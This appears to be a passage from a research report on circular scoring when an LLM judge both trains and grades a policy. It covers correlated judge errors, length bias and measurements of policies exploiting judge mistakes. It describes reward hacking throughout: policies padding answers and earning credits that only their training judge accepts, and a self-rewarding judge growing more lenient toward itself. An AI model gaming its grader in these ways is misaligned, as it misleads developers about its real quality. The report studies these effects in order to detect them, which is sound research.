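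A judge's bias toward answers in a particular position adds little to score inflation, because the policy can't control the order and a developer can randomise it. Length bias matters more, since any policy can learn to write longer answers. Changing judges won't reliably remove a bias that most judges have. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on evaluating search systems, points out that even judges from different families share pre-training text. It is more direct to control for length, or to test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

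### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often hope to average out such errors with a panel of judges. If n judges have errors of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation r, the variance of their mean error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, and however many judges join, it can never be worth more than 1/r.

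Kohli applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, using items labelled by 100 people each. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation, however large, could be worth more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Panels of ten people that Kohli simulated from the human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

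Better models don't seem to stop judges from sharing errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where a judge is wrong when it picks the worse answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Five open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.20.

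Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 4% of the labels were wrong and all three judges picked the truly better answer on those pairs, all three would be marked wrong on the same pairs. For judges with an apparent error rate of 8%, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.48, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter less.

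Bad labels probably don't explain the whole pattern, though. Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors, across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Nobody has established the cause. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models with GRPO, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

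The average correlation can also hide a few judges that fail together. In the open-weight panel, removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of the 319 RewardBench verdicts that the majority got wrong.

### Five classes of evaluation judge

The rest of this report sorts evaluation judges into five classes by their link to the training. The classification is the report's own.

| Class | Who or what grades the policy | Example |
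|---|---|---|
| Same judge | The training judge, with the same or lightly edited instructions | gpt-4o-mini marks rubrics in training and again in the final test |
| Same model in another role | The training judge's model doing a different grading task, or a model that wrote the policy's training text, rubrics or reference answers | GPT-4o grades a student that learned from its answers |
| Related model | A different model with a documented link to the training judge, such as a shared developer, base model, preference dataset or teacher | GPT-OSS-120B checks a policy that trained against GPT-OSS-20B |
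| Unrelated model | A model with no documented link | Claude checks a policy that trained against a GPT model |
| People or ground truth | Human raters, unit tests or known answers | Exact-match accuracy on math problems |

When two classes apply, the result belongs to the one higher in the table. A shared rubric is a separate fault and can occur in any class. Human raters who score by the training rubric, for example, will miss whatever it leaves out.

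The upper part of the order has reasonable support, since repeated votes from one model are very highly correlated and leakage falls as the link weakens. The difference between related and unrelated models is less dependable. *SynthAVE* found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but Kohli found only 0.44 within and 0.39 across, and his three most correlated pairs each joined models from different families. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no family effect distinguishable from zero after adjusting for capability. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies.

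In the same study, a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. If these figures held for the errors a policy learns to exploit, and all the judges' errors had equal variance, about 42% of the inflation would remain after switching from one frontier company's judge to another's, and about 7% after switching from an open-weight judge to a frontier judge. Both assumptions are doubtful, and a policy may learn exactly the errors that the two judges share. Still, a judge of very different strength may be a better check than an equally strong one from another company.

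### Cases that don't fit neatly

Suppose two companies each train a judge on answers from a third company's model. The judges have different developers and perhaps different base models, but they belong in the related class because they had the same teacher. Published experiments don't seem to have measured such a pair directly. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose leakage score was nearly as high when the judge's style had first passed through an intermediate model. This suggests that a model can pick up a judge's style indirectly, but they measured how much a judge favours a student, not the errors two judges share. Companies often don't disclose what their models trained on, so an outsider would probably classify the two judges as unrelated.

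Measuring errors can sometimes reveal a link between two models that isn't in public records. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, as far as Kim and colleagues know. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. A pair like this should count as related. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cautions that agreement alone cannot show whether models reasoned independently, saw the same benchmark questions in training, or inherited the same habits. The cause matters for predicting whether the overlap will extend to new kinds of answers, but shared errors inflate an already reported score whatever their cause. A low correlation on ordinary answers shouldn't reclassify a related pair as unrelated, because those answers may not contain the errors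 that a trained policy would exploit.

"Ground truth" labels sometimes come from models. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because models supplied some of its reference labels, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions. A policy's score against such labels belongs in the same class as scores given by those models. HealthBench scores belong in the class of the model that marks the answers, even though physicians wrote the rubrics.

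A reward model trained on human preferences is still a model. Old human judgments can enter the loop through it, because it learned from them and can supply the training signal. The essay on search systems argues that human judgment is the only signal that stays outside the loop, because a developer cannot build it into a system. This is true of fresh judgments on the current policy's answers, but not of old judgments that a reward model has learned from.

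## Which judge scored the published results

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the training judge, or a closely related model, also graded the reported results. *DoGMaTiQ* describes it as increasingly common for one language model to write a text and then score it, but that is not the same as circular scoring. A proper count would require reading the evaluation sections of a random sample of training papers, because abstracts often name the benchmark but not the model that graded the answers.

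Six papers that name both of their judges show the main arrangements, though not how common each is. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trains a small chat model on GPT-4's preferences. Three papers concern self-rewarding models. One is by Yuan and colleagues. In another, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also judges its own judgments. The third, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), trains two judges inside one model to agree with each other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) covers rubric training.

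The table below covers prominent papers and some of their successors, not a random sample. It overrepresents self-rewarding and underrepresents rubric training, so its proportions are not estimates for the literature.

Most of the papers report one of two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answer with a baseline model's on each of 805 prompts, and the score is the policy's win rate. The baseline was originally OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and AlpacaEval 2 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

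| Paper and policy | Training judge | Evaluation judge | Class | Human or ground-truth check | Gain under the evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 13 simulated annotators | The same 13 | Same judge | Crowdworkers | Win rate, 36.7% to 46.8% |
| Tunstall and colleagues, Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Same model in another role | Four multiple-choice tests | MT-Bench, 6.64 to 7.34 |
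| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | The policy | GPT-4 | Unrelated model | The researchers' own votes on 50 prompts; nine standard tests | Win rate, 9.9% to 20.4% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama 3 8B | The policy | GPT-4 | Unrelated model | Human rankings, to test the judge only | Length-controlled win rate, 25.5% to 39.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, repeat of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct | The policy | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated model | Two tests with known answers | Length-controlled win rate, 23.5% to 24.0% |
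| Zhou and colleagues, their own method on the same policy | Two judges inside the policy | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated model | Two tests with known answers | Length-controlled win rate, 22.1% to 35.0% |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two small Qwen models | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-OSS-120B | Unrelated model | None in the main results | No starting score in the main results |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the same policies | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Related model | None in the main results | No starting score in the main results |

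The gain is the difference between the policy's score just before it began training on a judge's verdicts and its score afterwards, which can be smaller than the headline figure. The abstract of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a rise from 22.9% to 39.4%, starting from Meta's released Llama 3 model. Before any self-rewarding, the researchers fine-tuned that model on judging examples built from human rankings, which brought it to 25.5%. When they tested the released model themselves, it scored 24.6%, not 22.9%.

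Zhou and colleagues also ran their experiments on a weaker version of Mistral 7B, which they had first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. An OpenAI model wrote those examples, so the weaker version is a borderline case for the unrelated class, and the table uses the other version.

All six papers used OpenAI models as evaluation judges. Any preference peculiar to OpenAI's models could therefore affect every row, whatever its class.

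### GPT-4 as labeller and examiner

Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each from other models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. GPT-4 also graded the finished model, Zephyr, on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

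The researchers call this the main limitation of their study. They write that GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it", meaning models that learned from its outputs, and that it also favours wordy answers that may be incorrect.

One pass over the preference data raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00. The AlpacaEval win rate barely changed, going from 85.7% to 86.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on each figure. The final model, trained for three passes, reached 7.34 and 90.6%. After one pass the model already ranked its training pairs perfectly, a sign of strong overfitting, and the researchers were surprised that further training did not hurt its benchmark results. These benchmarks could not be used to determine whether the extra passes made the answers better or only fitted them more closely to GPT-4's preferences.

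Training on answers that GPT-4 rated highly does not guarantee a high score from GPT-4 in the test, though. Fine-tuning the model directly on the answers GPT-4 had rated highest, instead of training it on preferences, lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19 and its win rate from 85.7% to 78.5%.

Circularity probably matters more for the claim in the paper's abstract that Zephyr surpasses Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench. Zephyr scored 7.34 and the larger model scored 6.86, but only Zephyr had learned from the judge's preferences, because Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat on human feedback. Zephyr trailed the larger model on three of the four multiple-choice tests and led on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Those tests measure knowledge, not conversation, so they can't show which is the better chat model. They also compare finished models, so they don't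 show what the preference training changed.

Research on search engines shows that this kind of circularity can distort a ranking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) concludes that an evaluation is invalid when the language model that reorders a search system's results also grades them. One search system that included a language-model grader scored 0.81 when a language model judged its results and 0.63 when people did. When the grader and the reordering model were the same, the automatic and human evaluations disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs among the top 60 systems. A table of chat models similarly mixes developers who used GPT-4's preferences with developers who did not, although the search systems selected results and did not train on the grader's verdicts.

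Public datasets make it easy to train and score a model with the same judge. A developer who trains on UltraFeedback and reports an AlpacaEval score has used GPT-4 in both roles without calling it during training. A reward model can make the link harder to see. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares its results with those of SPPO, another method for improving Llama 3 8B, whose reward model learned from a large set of human and GPT-4 data. GPT-4 graded both. SPPO's length-controlled win rate was 38.8%, against 39.4% for Meta-Rewarding. Any circularity in this comparison would have favoured SPPO.

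### The same annotators in both roles

Dubois and colleagues deliberately used the same judge for training and evaluation. The judge was a set of 13 simulated annotators, each a prompt to an OpenAI model, which differed in wording, examples and underlying model. The annotators compared pairs of answers from the starting policy on 10,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. They trained a reward model on these verdicts and used it to score the policy during reinforcement learning. The same 13 annotators, without the flips, then compared the trained policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

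The researchers wanted a cheap way to compare training methods, and they say they weren't trying to produce a good model. They also ran a parallel version with human labels and human graders to check that the methods ranked in the same order. The simulated annotators gave the best-performing method a gain of 10.1 points in win rate, but crowdworkers preferred its model no more often than the starting model. The simulated annotators' systematic preferences, including one for longer answers, can explain this gap, but their random flips can't, because that noise doesn't carry over to a fresh grading.

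The policy learns from the annotators' judgements only through a reward model, so the annotators' final grading can expose mistakes that the reward model added. It did so here, where the simulated win rate rose and then fell as the researchers optimised harder against the reward model. A similar pattern appeared when people supplied both the labels and the grades.

The researchers also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and grader, and the win rate showed no such fall. They warn that this result would mislead developers into thinking they can keep optimising for much longer than they really can. The single GPT-4 prompt was also far more consistent than the crowdworkers, with a variance of 0.1 in each annotator's verdicts, compared with 0.35. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model.

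If so, the expected decline did not appear because a reward model trained on consistent labels adds few mistakes of its own for the final grading to reveal. GPT-4's own mistakes affect both the labels and the grades, so this evaluation cannot detect them.

### Self-rewarding models report an outside judge

GPT-4 models scored the headline results in all three papers, while the policies came from Meta or Mistral. Those results therefore don't rely on the grades a self-rewarding model gives its own answers during training.

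Yuan and colleagues used a different judge for each of three jobs. The policy labelled its own training pairs, Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop, and GPT-4 graded the final models. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted disagreements as ties. The second version of the model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

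The researchers also checked the results without GPT-4. For 50 prompts, three of them compared each version's answer with one from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, without knowing which was which, and took a majority vote. Later versions won by larger margins, in agreement with GPT-4. This check is useful but small, and the three researchers could still see the length of the answers, which had more than doubled by the third version.

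Tests with known answers did not show the same improvement. Between the first and third versions, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled, accuracy fell on three of the tests:

- on the math problems of GSM8K, from 60.3% to 57.7%;
- on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, from 57.5% to 53.1%;
- on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 35.5% to 31.9%.

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model's score stayed at 69%. The researchers had expected little movement because their training prompts had little to do with these skills, and they noted that OpenAI had seen similar losses when it trained on human feedback. These tests don't contradict GPT-4's verdict on open-ended answers, since they measure something else. They suggest that the gain lay in how the model presented what it already knew, which is close to the researchers' own reading. The researchers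 also found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning on AlpacaEval.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for the reward and another for the final evaluation leaves open a question that "may require a deeper analysis than we have provided".

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* illustrates why a self-rewarding model's own scores should not be used to report its results. The researchers had successive versions of the judge score answers from the original Llama 3 model out of 5. After two rounds of judge training, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7, although the model that wrote the answers had not changed. The cause was probably the "meta-judge". In this role, the model being trained compared pairs of its own judgments and chose which ones to reinforce. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and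 98% in the second.

A fixed bias in the judge would cancel out when the gain is calculated, but a self-rewarding judge changes between rounds. If the researchers had scored the starting policy with the first judge and the trained policy with the latest one, the latest judge's more lenient scoring alone would have added about 0.6 points to the measured gain.

An outside judge removes that problem but may still share errors with the inside one. In the same paper, the researchers tested whether training had made the model a better judge by measuring its agreement with gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that Zhou and colleagues name as AlpacaEval 2's grader. On pairs of answers that the judge had ranked highest and lowest, agreement rose from 61.7% before self-rewarding to 64.5% after the fourth round. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement did not last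 through the later rounds. The researchers attribute this to a growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-ranked ones. Alternatively, the model may have been moving towards GPT-4's preferences more reliably than towards people's. In that case, some of the benchmark gain would come from matching the grader's preferences, even though GPT-4 supplied no labels.

Zhou and colleagues found that their less capable policy, Mistral 7B, was too weak a judge to help its own training. When prompted to judge, it picked the better answer in only about 50% of test pairs, which is chance. DPO also produces a second judge inside the same model, which rates an answer by how much more probable training has made it, and the two judges disagreed on about half of the pairs. After three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the policy's MT-Bench score had fallen from 5.68 to 5.55 and its length-controlled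 win rate was still 10.7%.

The paper's own method trains the two internal judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. On the same weak policy, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% and the MT-Bench score from 5.39 to 6.18. GPT-4 models again did the grading, and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K again hardly changed.

### How answer length changed the gains

Longer answers can raise a self-rewarding model's scores from both itself and GPT-4, because both judges tend to favour length. The average AlpacaEval answer from Yuan and colleagues' model grew from 1,092 characters in the first version to 1,552 in the second and 2,552 in the third, and they note that the added length may have contributed to the higher win rates.

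Answers were already growing longer before self-rewarding. In *AlpacaFarm*, they averaged 278 characters before training. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and reinforcement learning raised it to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, the word fragments that models process, but the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens, so it must be in characters.) When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model listed them in a single sentence, while the trained model wrote a sentence or so about each.

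A second result from that study suggests how large the effect is. The researchers told ChatGPT to keep its answers below 1,000 characters to make them comparable with the others, and it won 61.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% in AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different simulated annotator. The limit probably accounts for much of the 28-point difference, though the change of annotator may account for some of it.

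AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from several factors, including the difference in length between the two answers, then calculates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. The adjustment still relies on GPT-4's verdicts, so it can correct for a preference for length but not for other preferences, such as one for confident language.

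Two of the papers report both versions and the answer lengths, which shows how much the adjustment matters:

| Training run | Average length, before and after | Raw gain, points | Length-controlled gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B | 965 to 1,192 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-rewarding, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,549 to 2,871 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 953 to 1,941 | 17.9 | 14.1 |
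| Method of Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,576 to 2,161 | 18.3 | 13.0 |
| Self-rewarding with a length rule, Llama 3 8B | 1,943 to 2,005 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 1,943 to 2,003 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct shows the largest difference. Answers nearly doubled in length, and almost all of the raw gain disappeared after the length adjustment. Over the two rounds after the first, the raw win rate rose from 26.1% to 28.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that self-rewarding may produce a "false improvement" through length bias.

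That result came from a rival method on a much smaller model than the one Yuan and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that their gain was equally hollow. The researchers' blind votes in the original study supported the gain, and no length-controlled figure is available for it. But the raw gain of 10.5 points came with an even larger relative increase in length, which could plausibly explain a large part of it.

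The Llama 3 rows come from training that discouraged long answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with nearly equal scores as ties and uses length to break them. A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how close the scores must be. If the judge's scores for one prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, the shortest answer that scores at least 4.8 becomes the preferred answer, and the longest answer that scores 3.2 or less becomes the rejected one.

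They varied ρ in the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, which started from the same third-round model each time:

| ρ | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no length rule) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Shortening the answers by an eighth lowered the raw win rate by about four points and raised the adjusted rate by about one. A developer who chose ρ by the raw rate would have switched the rule off, while one who used the adjusted rate would have picked the strongest setting. GPT-4 supplied no labels here, so the difference between the settings has little to do with whether it is a training judge.

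Length control doesn't guarantee that the remaining gain is real. Longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs, and then the adjustment removes some real quality. The adjustment also depends on the fitted model correctly predicting what GPT-4 would have preferred at equal length, which is harder to know when the lengths are far apart. On plain Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues' method doubled answer length and still showed a length-controlled gain of 14.1 points. That is better evidence than the raw gain of 17.9, but nobody in the study read the answers to see what the extra text contained.

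Replacing the inside judge with an outside one does not necessarily remove length bias either. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, Starling-RM-34B, as the training judge for the first round. The length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the policy judged itself and 25.5% before the round began. The researchers think the reward model's preference for long answers may explain the result.

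### One grader and one set of rubrics

Rubric training creates more opportunities for circular scoring, because training and evaluation can share a grader, a rubric writer or both. Gunjal and colleagues reused their training grader. This is a natural choice, since researchers who have trained a model on rubrics already have a working grader and many criteria in the right format.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-120B graded two small Qwen policies that had trained against either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the grader's own family. The policies trained against GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than those trained against Qwen2.5-3B in seven of eight comparisons across four benchmarks with pass-or-fail marks for each criterion, and in all eight with ratings from 0 to 10. Some of the differences are tiny. On HealthBench, the stronger policy scored 0.261 after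 training against one judge and 0.260 after training against the other.

GPT-OSS-20B may be the better teacher because it is the larger of the two training judges. Or it may share errors with the grader, a related model, so that a policy trained to satisfy one also satisfies the other. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the same model grades every policy. A grader from a third developer could distinguish them, and the researchers already had a candidate in DeepSeek-V3.2, which was on the panel they used to check the training judges' verdicts.

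That panel treated the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the correct verdict. Two of the three are OpenAI models, so an error they share with GPT-OSS-20B, also from OpenAI, could become the majority verdict and make GPT-OSS-20B look more accurate than it is.

Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to doubt that the family link matters much. It used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as judges to improve the answers of frozen policies. In one test, the judge's feedback guided a single revision, and GPT-OSS-120B was the stated grader. In the other, the judge chose which partly written answers to continue. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced larger gains than GPT-OSS-20B in every matched revision comparison, and it also led in all 12 comparisons of the partial-answer test. Any advantage GPT-OSS-20B had from being in the same family as the grader was too small to outweigh whatever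 made the Qwen model the better guide. But selection and a single revision are less likely to exploit a judge's errors than thousands of training updates are.

In these tests, the judge and the final grader shared a rubric as well as a model family. The judge used the question's rubric when it chose or commented on an answer, and the final grader then applied a rubric to the same question. The policy never saw the criteria, but the judge in effect had the marking scheme. Choosing the best of 40 answers this way gave an average gain of 17.2 points over a single answer, compared with 7.8 points for the best of four. Some of this gain is real, since an answer that meets more of a good rubric's criteria is a better answer. But someone with a new question would have to write a rubric first to get the same gain.

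The paper tests its trained policies with rubrics that differ to varying degrees from the training rubrics. For medicine, the policies are trained on the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, which has machine-written criteria. One medical test uses 500 held-out questions from that dataset, so the questions are new but the rubrics come from the same process. The other is HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. The science tests also include a held-out set from the training dataset and a separate benchmark, ResearchQA, whose rubrics come from published survey articles. A policy that had learned only patterns specific to the training rubrics should improve less on HealthBench and ResearchQA than on the held-out questions.

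The paper's main comparisons are between judging methods, so they don't include the starting scores needed to check this. The nearest substitute is in the experiments on frozen policies, where the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B policy scored 26.4% on the held-out medical set and 36.5% on the science set when it answered directly. After training, the same policy scored between 23.9% and 28.5% on medicine and between 30.2% and 34.9% on science, depending on the judge and its instructions. Taken at face value, training brought little gain in medicine and a loss in science. But the two sets of experiments may have used different prompts or sampling settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Grading the untrained policies under the same conditions as the trained ones would settle the matter.

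## What a held-out model judge finds

A direct way to check for inflated scores is to grade the same answers with both the training judge and a reference judge. If both judges use the same rubric, any difference between their scores comes from how they apply it. A difference that grows during training suggests the policy is learning to write things that only the training judge credits.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this comparison on medical and science questions, using a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference judge. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs that differed only in the subject and the training judge. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the training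 judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts.

### New credits that the panel rejects

A training judge's score can rise because the answers get better, because the judge makes more mistakes in the policy's favour, or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel models reject. In the electricity example, if the training judge newly credits the heating criterion (weight 4) and the appliance criterion (weight 2), and the whole panel rejects only the heating credit, the exploitation rate is 4/6, or 67%.

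With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy improved at first, with the panel's score in medicine rising from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 350, then slipping to 0.360 by step 450. In science it rose only from 0.302 to 0.357 before levelling off. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rate also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

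With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the steady rate may just be the judge's ordinary error. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of all medical criteria, and those answers met roughly 30% of the criteria. So about one credit in six was wrong before any training. The same rough calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives about one in three, well below the 65% that the rate reached with that judge.

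The researchers call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. But a rising rate doesn't always mean that the policy is finding new mistakes to exploit. The policy writes fresh answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria that failed at the previous one pass by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance passes make up more of the new credits, and many may be borderline cases that the panel rejects.

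GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. The bare claim about heating belongs here.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

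The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric marking rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. However, both training judges came from OpenAI, so the similarity could also come from traits that OpenAI's models share.

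### The same runs on HealthBench

To check the medical results on another set of rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge: panel's score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

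The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost part of its gain, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B kept almost all of its gain. The paper reports the loss as a quarter of the gain, but the scores it lists give about a fifth. Even after the decline, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored higher on HealthBench than it had before training. The held-out judge, GPT-4.1, has the same developer as both training judges, which would tend to hide a decline, so finding one makes this check more convincing.

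### A diagnostic that uses no second judge

Having three frontier models mark every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers to a prompt. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, first given the prompt alone and then with the rubric added, and subtract the second average from the first.

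The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as with it. In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, it came closest to zero partway through training and then stalled or reversed. In every run, this turning point was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

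The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it has the rubric, and the policy did so. In medicine, the panel scored those answers at 0.75 to 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, about twice the policy's best score without the rubric. The untrained policy already scored 0.75 with the rubric. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

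The gap measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to the rubric. It can therefore detect when training against a judge no longer moves the policy toward the rubric, but not when the rubric itself leaves something out.

### When the rubric is at fault

Even an accurate judge rewards the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the run with the least sign of exploitation. On 500 prompts, the three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

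When judging without a rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

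The rubrics partly explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The researchers describe these links as correlations and did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the problem.

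The models judging without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions are another kind of rubric, and they work against the long answers that the training rubric encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, where penalties carried 22.5% of the weight, the two ways of judging agreed on 58.5% of the prompts with a clear winner under both, compared with 27.8% for the training rubrics. The overall rating still fell, but only by 0.24.

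*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different policy, different judges and three random seeds per setting. Qwen3-4B trained against Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on its consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. When told only that a baby had a fever, a trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the consensus criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

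The study then had two judges, from different developers, compare trained and untrained answers without any rubric. They disagreed only in science.

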